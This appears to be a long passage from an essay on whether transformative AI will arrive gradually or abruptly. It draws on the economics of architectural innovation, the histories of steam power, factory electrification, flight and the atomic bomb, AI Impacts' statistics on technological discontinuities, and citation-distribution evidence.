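A firm can have all the right parts and still fail because it doesn't notice that the way they fit together has changed. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they work together. For a maker of ceiling fans, a better blade is an incremental innovation. Central air conditioning is a radical one, because both the components and the links between them are new. A portable fan uses much the same blade, motor and controls but puts them together differently, which makes it an *architectural* innovation.

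Architectural changes are hard for established firms because their knowledge is built into their organization and habits. Once the design of a fan has settled, for example, its maker forms a blade group and a motor group, which learn what to tell each other and what to ignore. Engineers also learn which solutions usually work. These habits save time as long as the design stays the same, but they make new problems hard to notice when the design changes, because the two groups keep discussing things that no longer matter.

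Henderson and Clark studied makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position the patterns for making computer chips. In 1973 Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners, which press the patterned mask against the silicon wafer. Newer proximity aligners held the mask slightly above the wafer. This reduced damage but required a precise gap, which depended on how several components worked together. Kasper only slightly modified its old mechanism. When customers complained, it blamed errors in their processing, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. Its engineers examined Canon's better machine and declared it a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. By 1986 Canon had 67% of all sales of proximity aligners to date, and Kasper had 8%.

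A new entrant took the lead in each of the industry's four architectural changes, even though the established firms usually invested heavily in the new equipment. Perkin-Elmer, the leader in the late 1970s, correctly forecast how individual components would improve but did not foresee how those improvements would combine in a rival design. Someone who forecasts AI progress from separate trends in chips, data and training methods could make the same mistake.

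The study explains convincingly how such failures happen, but it doesn't show how common they are. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples, and they acknowledge that other problems, including rapid changes of management, contributed to Kasper's decline.

### Resistance from those who lose

People who would lose from a system-wide change can also slow it down. Suppose a reorganisation gives each of 100 people a gain of 0.5 and each of four others a loss of 5. The total gain is 50 and the total loss is 20, so the winners could compensate the losers and everyone could be better off. Without compensation, each loser loses ten times as much as each winner gains, and so has a stronger reason to organise. If the four also run the departments that must carry out the change, they can delay it for years.

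Avi Goldfarb, one of the economists behind the two-decision model, argued in an interview published by UX Magazine (2026) that internal resistance is often a bigger obstacle to reorganising around AI than the technology's limits. At the level of whole countries, the scientific background to the economics Nobel Prize (2025) lists openness to technological change among the conditions that the historian Joel Mokyr found necessary for sustained growth.

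Resistance complicates claim (b). It can make a gradual reform slower than an abrupt one, because opponents get a new chance to stop the reform at each stage. A political upheaval that removes these opponents may cause great damage but still make later changes easier.

### Does lower output mean slower invention?

In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, output falls precisely because more people are inventing, so the fall doesn't mean that technological progress has slowed. Howitt and Aghion (2020), in *Ajustement macroéconomique aux technologies multi-usages*, likewise start from the idea that a general-purpose technology speeds up technological change by setting off a wave of secondary inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found a stronger productivity slowdown in the era of information technology than in that of electrification, even though they considered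 information technology the more "revolutionary" of the two. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the aligner industry, where the leading firms kept losing their position, yet the smallest feature that the machines could produce shrank from at least 15 microns to less than half a micron in about 25 years.

Innovation can slow if the makers and users of a technology don't coordinate. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) argues that both sides innovate "too little, too late" when they deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions. Each side's inventions are worth more if the other side also innovates, but neither receives the full benefit of its own work. Progress may slow further if neither can predict what the other will develop.

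The reorganisation may also take up the researchers' own time. Suppose a laboratory of 100 researchers assigns 30 of them to rebuild its software for two years, which takes 60 researcher-years away from research. If the new software then makes everyone 20% more productive, the laboratory recovers the loss after another three years. The rebuilding therefore brings transformative AI closer if it is more than five years away, but delays it if it is only three years away. By contrast, accountants and hospital managers who reorganise their work around AI take few people away from AI research, and the fees they pay may fund more of it.

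A productivity slump is also weak evidence that any reorganisation is under way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) considers four reasons why productivity might disappoint while technology seems to be advancing rapidly. The hopes for the technology may be false, the statistics may miss its benefits, a few firms may capture the gains while others waste resources competing for them, or the economy may need time to restructure. The paper favours the last explanation. But all four would lead us to expect slow growth, so a forecaster needs other evidence of reorganisation, such as firms spending heavily on retraining and new processes.

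### Can newcomers start afresh?

Newcomers have no outdated habits to unlearn and no customers who depend on the old product, but Henderson and Clark note that newcomers still have to learn how the new parts fit together. In the break-even example, a newcomer must build the same ten complements without the income of 100 a year that supports the established firm in the meantime. If all ten are necessary, its investors have to put up 100 before seeing any return.

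Countries that adopt late can benefit from the mistakes of others. David and Wright point out that British factories electrified more slowly than American ones at first but had caught up by the end of the 1930s, partly because they could adopt a well-developed technology. But adopting late does little to bring forward the date at which a technology first becomes transformative, since some country has to adopt it first.

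Newcomers also can't replace everything around them. A new clinic built around AI still needs licences, insurers and referrals from the existing medical system. Telephone networks are an extreme case, because a young firm could sell a better switchboard but could hardly build a second national network to use it in. According to AEI (2024), automatic switchboards date from the 1880s, but AT&T used them sparingly, and the number of human operators reached about 180,000 in the 1930s. The last hand-operated switchboard in the United States closed in 1991.

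### Is the long-run gain worth the delay?

In the break-even example, the firm eventually comes out ahead in both cases, assuming that its gain of 50 a year lasts indefinitely and that a unit of output is worth the same whenever it arrives. If the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, the project that needs all ten complements breaks even after year 15 instead of year 12. At that discount rate, the project would never break even if the gain were less than about 16 a year.

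Rapid progress creates another risk. If a different technology makes the ten complements useless in year 11, the firm has spent 100 to gain 50. Similarly, a company may spend years adapting its work to the weaknesses of current AI systems, only to find that their successors have different ones. It can therefore make sense for each company to wait, even though the economic effects of AI arrive later if they all do. But more capable AI might shorten the delay by helping to build the complements. If it cut the building time from ten years to two, at the same total cost, the firm would break even after year 4.

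The strongest reason to accept the delay is that small changes may never reach the better system. In the earlier example, the modular retailer that uses AI without messages earns 7.5. Adding messages lowers its payoff to 7, and becoming integrated without adding messages lowers it to 6, but making both changes raises it to 10. A manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only those that help will stay at 7.5. This position is a *local optimum*, better than everything one step away but worse than something further away.

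Anyone in that position will also draw the wrong conclusion from experience, because two careful trials have shown that messages and integration each do harm. The same could happen in AI research. If engineers have spent ten years adapting chips, software and training methods to one kind of neural network, a better kind may perform worse in every comparison that uses them. Progress with the established design would then look steady and reliable until someone paid for rebuilding all three together.

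The argument shows that a better system may exist, but not that any particular upheaval will lead to it. If an organisation can have or lack each of ten features, it has ten single changes to try but 1,023 possible combinations of changes, many of which will make things worse. The cheapest way to search is for many small firms or research groups to try different combinations at their own expense, so that most can fail without disrupting everyone else. This works for shops and for small neural networks that are cheap to train, but much less well for national power grids, legal systems, or training runs that only a few companies can afford.

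## Case histories: steam, electricity, flight and the atomic bomb

Models can show how small steps or system-wide changes would affect the pace of progress, but not which mattered more in practice. For that, people on both sides of the debate turn to famous inventions, often the steam engine, the electric motor, the aeroplane and the atomic bomb. The history of each can be described as slow accumulation or as sudden change.

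### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the air pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Every stroke heated the cylinder and cooled it again, which wasted a great deal of coal. Engineers came to rate engines by their *duty*, the number of pounds of water that an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, gives these figures:

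| Date | Engine | Duty (millions) | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Average Newcomen engine | 5.6 | |
| 1772 | John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine | 9.5 | 69% |
| From 1776 | James Watt's first pumping engines | 18 | 90% |
| Later | Watt's established design | 26 | 44% |
| 1825 | New engines on trial in Cornwall | 42 | 62% |

Much of the steam engine's improvement looks gradual. Smeaton built a test engine at his house and varied one part at a time until he found the best proportions. Watt's design kept improving after its introduction. The last gain came from Cornish engineers, who used steam at higher pressure and shared what they learned with competitors. If every doubling counts equally, Watt's first engines accounted for about a third of the total improvement between 1769 and 1825.

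Skipping steps could also go badly. In 1728 Mårten Triewald, who had built several steam engines in England, installed one at a Swedish mine. Its cylinder was 36 inches, a size that hardly anyone had tried. The engine's parts were out of proportion, and it kept breaking down. The mine abandoned it in 1734, and the failure discouraged others in Sweden from trying steam.

Watt began with small changes too. He tried a wooden cylinder and measured out just enough cold water to condense the steam. He found that a hot cylinder saved fuel but reduced power, because some of the cold water boiled and spoiled the vacuum. No adjustment to Newcomen's design could avoid this trade-off. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a second vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) calls the move from Newcomen to Watt a "massive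 leap forward" and describes the later gains as less dramatic.

Whether that is right depends on where the leap begins and ends. From the average engine of 1769 to Watt's established design, duty rose 4.7-fold, and it rose only 1.6-fold afterwards. From Smeaton's engine to Watt's first ones it rose 1.9-fold, and afterwards 2.3-fold. The second comparison is fairer to Newcomen's design, since it sets a good engine against a good engine. (The Cornish figure also flatters slightly, because a bushel of coal weighed 94 pounds in Cornwall and 84 in Newcastle.)

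The size of the jump in years is even less certain. Watt's first step was worth 65 years of progress if engines had been improving by 1% a year, but less than four years at the pace of the table's first two rows. Although it was the largest step in the series, it was not a radical innovation by Arthur's test.

The use of steam grew without any comparable jump. Steam supplied about 6% of the power in British mining and manufacturing in 1760, 21% in 1800, 47% in 1830 and 90% in 1870. Nuvolari thinks the early shares are somewhat too high because they omit many small windmills and watermills. Steam drew level with water more than fifty years after Watt's first engines. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann, whose estimates Nuvolari reports, found that steam's direct savings were minor until the 1830s.

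### Electricity in factories

A factory could replace its water wheel with a steam engine and leave most other things as they were. Electricity eventually required a different kind of factory, as Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires*. In the old system, one large engine turned long steel shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to machines standing in rows. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was working. American manufacturers moved away from this system in three stages:

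1. From 1883, some replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. In the early 1890s, some began to use *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors.
3. In *unit drive*, every machine had its own motor. Owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work, and put cranes and skylights where the shafts had been. This became the usual method only in the 1920s.

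The following table shows the share of the horsepower driving factory machinery that came from electric motors, and the growth in manufacturing output per hour of work. Both series are from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric share | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 27% |
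| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

The first series shows a technology spreading steadily for forty years, while the second shows no benefit for thirty years and then a surge. Paul David, who later wrote with Wright on the same subject, made this delay famous in a 1990 paper comparing the dynamo with the computer. According to History News Network's summary, light bulbs were available by 1879 and London and New York had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

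Factories gained more from higher output than from energy savings, which were too small to explain the surge. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. These were early enthusiasts speaking at technical meetings, so their results were probably better than average.

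Other manufacturers had good reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and few wanted to write them off early. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to individual motors. Cheap power from large utilities came later still. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Some engineers remained unconvinced, and one at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926.

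The productivity surge of the 1920s also had causes other than electric motors. David and Wright found faster productivity growth in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but they name two, electrification and rising wages. The end of mass immigration had made labour scarce, and industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work at the same time as electricity made it easier.

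As unit drive spread, giving each machine its own motor, electricity's share of horsepower rose faster than its share of the work. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, while a group motor only had to meet the average demand of its machines.

### Powered flight

On 17 December 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled, powered flights in a heavier-than-air machine. The first flight lasted 12 seconds, and the longest covered 260 metres in 59 seconds.

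Other people had been getting close for years. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s, some of around 250 metres, before a crash killed him in 1896. That same year, Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered model flew about a kilometre. The Wrights flew gliders from 1900 to 1902 and tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel. Their longest flight of 1903 was only slightly longer than Lilienthal's best glides and much shorter than the flight of Langley's model.

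The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower, much less than the 52 of the engine in Langley's full-sized aeroplane. But Langley's machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights succeeded. He lacked an adequate way to control it in the air. The Wrights had largely solved that problem with their 1902 glider, so someone who thinks control was the real breakthrough would date it a year before the famous flight.

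People first became able to take off under power, steer and land safely in 1903, and none of the earlier records shows this change. The ability had little practical value at first. A gust of wind wrecked the 1903 aeroplane on the day of its first successful flights, and it never flew again. Two years later, the Wrights could stay up for 39 minutes and cover 39 kilometres.

Measuring by speed gives yet another date. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) compares ways of crossing the Atlantic. The average speed of sailing ships doubled in roughly 300 years. Steamships doubled their speed in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. Aircraft enter this comparison only in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber by the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland.

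### The atomic bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered at the end of 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. Six and a half years later, the United States tested a bomb that released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT. In between, physicists measured neutrons, purified graphite, separated uranium and made plutonium, but none of these advances produced a nuclear explosion before the test.

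The physicists had a better measure: k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out after 1/(1 − k) fissions on average, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the reaction grows for as long as k stays there. Researchers gradually improved their test piles until k passed 1 in Chicago in December 1942, in a reactor that first ran at half a watt. In a bomb, k can be about 2, and some eighty doublings in less than a millionth of a second split roughly a kilogram of material, releasing energy equivalent to nearly 20 kilotons of TNT.

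Progress in k was therefore gradual, but progress in yield was abrupt. According to Korzekwa, the energy in a given weight of conventional explosive rose by only 20% in the century before 1945. The first atomic bombs, which weighed about five tons, released some 4,000 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. At the earlier rate, that much progress would have taken about 4,500 years.

Two other measures, cost per unit of explosive energy and deaths per raid, show no such jump. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and its three explosions in 1945 released the energy of about 60,000 tons of TNT. That is about $33,000 per ton, far more than TNT itself cost, although most of the money went into plants that also supplied later bombs. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people, comparable to the toll at Hiroshima, though it took nearly 300 bombers instead of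 one.

Yudkowsky's example of a threshold is the critical pile. The physicists had warning, because they knew from theory beforehand that the threshold lay at k = 1, but the public had no warning because it didn't know about the project. AI researchers can measure many things about their systems, but they have no theory for predicting which value of which measure would make AI transformative.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

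Korzekwa worked on AI Impacts' research into discontinuities and noticed four regularities in the histories he read:

- The first version of a technology is almost always poor. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks.
- Progress often speeds up afterwards. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the first laser in 1960. Thirty such doublings make a billionfold increase.
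- Less famous advances usually come shortly before the famous one. Flashes powered by explosives, for example, had already beaten ordinary lamps in the 1940s.
- Experts disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to be viable.

The first two patterns make sense together, because people trying to make something work at all will sacrifice everything else, which leaves many easy improvements for later. The designers of a transatlantic aeroplane, for example, sacrifice payload for range. If AI follows the same pattern, the first system with some decisive new ability will be bad at using it, but the warning may be short. A system at 1% of a useful level that doubles in performance every six months reaches that level in a little over three years.

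Korzekwa considers the atomic bomb the clearest exception to the first pattern. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce material, so its engineers solved the practical problems before the first test. He infers that a government spending billions of dollars could likewise produce an AI capability that is dangerous in its first version. But physics also partly explains the exception. A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of material, and a bomb with only slightly more can easily be more powerful than any conventional one. The exception applies to AI only if AI has a similar threshold or if its developers also have a strong reason to skip the crude version.

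Korzekwa gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong. He mentions computer hardware as a counterexample to the second pattern, since it has improved smoothly through several changes of technology. He also warns that most of his cases were suspected discontinuities suggested by the public, and that the project favoured cases with clear measures of progress.

This objection is serious because a list of suspected discontinuities will be full of inventions with a dramatic first success. It will contain few like the mobile phone, which many firms improved over decades without a decisive moment. The pattern of poor first versions can't help predict a technology with no clear first version. Korzekwa also leaves out most record-breaking ships and buildings because their size came from money and ambition rather than new methods. The same reason might apply to an AI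 system that becomes transformative because a company trained a familiar design with far more computing power.

### Do large transitions take decades?

Jason Crawford uses the history of steam and electricity to predict that AI will also take decades to transform the economy. His essay for Roots of Progress (2024) imagines someone who saw Newcomen's engine and concluded that engines would replace horses. That person would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Engines first had to become more efficient, turn wheels smoothly and become lighter, and tractors succeeded only with internal combustion instead of steam. For a while, railways increased the number of horses, because horses were still needed to carry goods from the station to the customer.

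Crawford sees the same process in AI. In 2024 it was good at helping programmers and making images, but it had little memory and could hardly plan. Some of those weaknesses have shrunk quickly, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But those weaknesses matter less to his argument than the need to adapt a technology to many uses and redesign the systems around it. His argument therefore concerns the economic date much more than the capability date.

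Crawford accepts that transitions have been getting faster. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he expects AI to take decades. But the same trend could support a shorter period. Steam took 118 years from Newcomen's engine to supply about half of British industrial power. Electric motors took about 36 years from their first use in a factory to supply more than half of American factory power. If the next transition were faster by the same factor, it would take about 11 years.

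This calculation is fragile. If we count from Watt's first engines in 1776, steam took only 54 years, and the same reasoning gives 24 years for AI instead of 11. The two cases also come from different countries, and electricity had an easier start because existing steam engines could generate the power and existing machines could use it. David's *Computer and Dynamo* describes such transitions as contingent and path-dependent, which is a reason not to expect them always to take forty years, or any other fixed time.

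It is also unclear when AI's transition began. Researchers built simple neural networks in the 1950s, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Depending on which of these marks the start, a forty-year transition would have ended in the 1990s or will end in 2052 or 2062. The 1990s date is plainly wrong, but either of the later dates is defensible.

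### What the cases leave open

Histories of famous inventions leave out most of the failures. Suppose inventors build a hundred crude first versions, of which ten improve quickly and ninety fail. Historians who write only about the ten will conclude that crude inventions always improve quickly, when only one in ten does. Estimating the chance that a crude new AI system will improve quickly requires the rate among all crude inventions, including the failures.

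The cases also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Without Watt, somebody else might soon have built an efficient engine. Watt complained to his business partner in 1782 that the same ideas seemed to occur to several people at once. William Symington patented a different improvement on Newcomen's engine in 1787, and in trials at a Scottish mine in 1791 his engines did about 80% as much work per unit of coal as Watt's. But Symington could learn from Watt, so the trials don't show how much longer an efficient engine would have taken without him.

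Watt may also have slowed others down. His patent covered nearly every way of improving on Newcomen's engine, and he and his partner used it to obstruct Jonathan Hornblower, who had patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781. Nuvolari judges that Watt's patent did great harm to innovation in steam. Engineers were not free to develop high-pressure engines until it expired in 1800. On balance, Watt's work could have brought the 42-million engine forward or delayed it by decades.

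Comparing factories that adopted electricity with those that didn't gives somewhat better evidence of its effects than a national total, which mixes electricity with everything else that changed in the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't. But owners who expected to grow may have been the first to buy motors, and the comparison leaves out any benefit that both groups shared.

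Physicists in several countries knew about fission by early 1939, and a peacetime government with a small budget might have taken until the 1950s or later to build an atomic bomb. Without a comparison case, nobody can tell how many years the Manhattan Project's $2 billion saved, so its history offers little help in estimating how much sooner a similar effort would produce transformative AI.

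## Statistics on many technologies and on long-run growth

Studying only famous inventions makes large jumps in technology seem more common than they are. Researchers can reduce that bias by examining many technologies, including some that advanced gradually. The results give a rough base rate for large jumps, which a forecaster can use as a starting point before considering anything specific to AI.

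### How often trends jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Its researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, which came from friends and readers, a cash prize for good examples, and Google searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They picked measures that looked likely to jump and for which they could find data, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They left out measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

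They then calculated how many years the advance to each new record would have taken at the earlier rate, and subtracted the years that had passed since the previous record. The earlier rate was usually a constant amount or a constant percentage a year. A result of ten years or more counted as substantial, and a hundred or more as large. They called a jump *robust* if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the new record a real departure from it.

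Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a critical temperature, show how to convert a jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. The first one, discovered in 1911, had a critical temperature of about 4 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvins, an average rise of 0.41 a year. In 1987 a ceramic known as YBCO raised the record to 93. The extra 58 kelvins would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate but took one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives a jump of 140 years.

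That figure assumes that the earlier trend was a straight line. If the record instead grew by a constant percentage, the rate from 1911 to 1986 was nearly 3% a year, and the same discovery equals only about 34 years of progress. The choice of curve matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the growth of the largest British warships had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster towards infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

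Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
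| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

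(The bomb's figure is higher than the 4,500 years in the case history because AI Impacts compares it with a slower earlier trend.)

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, 15 had one of at least a century, and 12 (32%) had one that was both that large and robust. These large robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the progress in a trend, or 38% in the trends that had any. The remaining progress wasn't all steady refinement, since it includes smaller and less certain jumps. Still, these figures fit claim (a), that nearly all progress comes from small changes, better than claim (c), that the decisive part comes from rare radical ones.

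Large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. If that rate applied to AI, a given measure would have about a 1.5% chance of such a jump within fifteen years. But a hundred independent measures would together have about one jump every ten years, and people would probably hear only about the measure that jumped.

### Is the base rate too high?

Because AI Impacts searched for jumps, its researchers describe their figures as something like an upper bound on how common jumps are. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He went through 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12, or 24%, had made a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, with a large robust jump at some point in their history. Spread over time, that is again roughly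 0.1% a year.

Sempere mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia entry and his own judgment. AI Impacts had studied eight of his 50 technologies in detail and found discontinuities in three, while he had rated seven as plausible big jumps. He may therefore have counted too many big jumps, though eight cases are too few to say by how much. For AI, he raised his estimate of the chance of a large robust jump to 30%, with a yearly chance of about 2% if AI is a technology that jumps at all. He admitted he had no principled method for this adjustment.

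AI Impacts considered several arguments that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies and found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. One argument is that developers can copy a finished AI system onto a huge number of machines at once. Copying can amplify an existing jump in the quality of the software, but it doesn't create one. Developers can copy an audio player in the same way, and a new player is normally only slightly better than the one it replaces.

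The study includes only two AI trends, so they are of little help. The best chess program was never more than about five years ahead of its trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, was less than ten years ahead, but the contest had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

### Which measures jump, and who could have known

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that most jumps occurred in features that are desirable but aren't a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind had an average of 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 had 0.7. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and none had a jump of a century or more. The ship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could send a shell 25 miles up, but its shells were small and it was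 only accurate enough to hit a city. An AI system could similarly leap ahead on one test because somebody paid for that result, without becoming much more useful.

Some jumps happened because one kind of progress couldn't affect a record until another kind reached a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If the aeroplane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes kept getting faster but couldn't fly far enough to cross until 1919, so sixteen years of improvement in speed entered the transatlantic record at once.

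Missiles crossed a similar threshold. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to travel at around 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. The first missile with enough range was therefore certain to break the speed record by an enormous margin. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this. A jump in AI may likewise be foreseeable from a narrower trend than the one people care about, such as how long a system can work before it makes a serious mistake.

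Jumps also tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The faster pace doesn't always last. After YBCO, the superconducting temperature record rose by 5.7 kelvins a year, up from 0.41, but the record for materials at ordinary pressure then stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. The Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

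### Why "years of earlier progress" can mislead for AI

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in fast-moving fields. If some measure of AI triples every year, a jump of only three years makes a system 27 times as capable by that measure. A ten-year jump multiplies the measure by 59,000, and a hundred-year jump would multiply it by a number with 48 digits. No single discovery will do that, so the base rate for century-sized jumps can't be applied to such a trend.

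One reader of Sempere's post gave the example of a hypothetical secret government project that spent a trillion dollars on AI when the leading projects cost about $100 million. Its budget would have been 10,000 times as large, but given how fast the computing power used in AI was growing at the time, it would have been slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as a substantial discontinuity.

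Another reader doubted that continuity on a chart matters. He argued that nearly anything can be made to look continuous with enough searching in archives, but that progress in shipbuilding did not look continuous to the Aztecs. This goes too far, because people who follow a smooth trend can use it to make forecasts. But he is right that the trend gives no warning to people who aren't following it. A base rate for jumps describes what the best-informed observers would have seen, and most of the people affected by transformative AI will not be among them.

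### Do citations show the size of advances?

Counting the largest jumps also does not show how the gains from smaller steps are distributed. Hanson proposed estimating this from citations. If AI advanced in unusually large lumps, he reasoned, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. He expected citations in machine learning to be about as unequal as in other fields.

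His test relies on *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), which divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. An aerospace engineering paper from 1999 with 20 citations had 3.5 times the average, while a developmental biology paper with 100 citations had only 2.6 times the average. After this adjustment, the distributions for all the fields studied had nearly the same shape, close to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve, with a variance of 1.3.

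On that curve, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations, and the top 10% receive about 44%. The 12% share falls between those of the two Pareto distributions discussed earlier, in which the largest 1% of steps provide 5% and 53% of the gain. If citations measured the size of advances, a handful of papers would not account for most of the progress in a field, and Hanson would be largely right about step sizes.

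Later work weakened the claim that every field has the same distribution. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) tested it on 184 fields. If the claim were true, about 10% of the papers in each field would be among the top 10% of all papers after the adjustment. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, while chance alone would produce about 13 such fields. It ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the study of paper and wood. Much of the difference came from uncited papers, and the distributions were more similar when these were excluded.

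*Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) reports a result more damaging to Hanson's purpose. Early citations follow a common curve, but the distributions diverge as papers age, especially in their tails. The tails contain the most-cited papers, which are the ones that matter for deciding whether a field depends on a few large advances.

There is some evidence that citations in computer science have become more unequal, as Hanson's opponents would predict. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers receive equal citations and approaches 1 if a single paper receives them all. It rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, and then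 fell slightly. However, Lu and colleagues didn't compare computer science with other fields, and their figures cover all of computer science, so this isn't quite the test Hanson asked for.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compares papers in other sciences that use AI with papers that don't. In every field examined, citations were distributed more unequally among the AI papers, with the top 20% of papers receiving about 80% of citations. But this finding concerns AI as a tool for chemists or biologists, so it is weak evidence about the size of the advances in AI itself.

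More seriously, citations may not measure the size of an advance. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, such as using a dataset or needing a standard reference for a familiar idea. They are also more likely to cite a paper that others have already cited. This alone can make the distribution of citations very unequal, even if every advance is equally large. Companies also keep some of their most valuable methods secret, so those methods receive no citations.

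Hanson himself also raised the possibility that researchers cite papers according to their rank in the field rather than how much they contributed. For example, the best paper in one field might improve performance by a factor of ten, and the best paper in another by 10%. If everyone in each field cites its best paper, the citation curves look identical even though the first field is far lumpier. Hanson thought this unlikely, but the adjusted citation data cannot rule it out.

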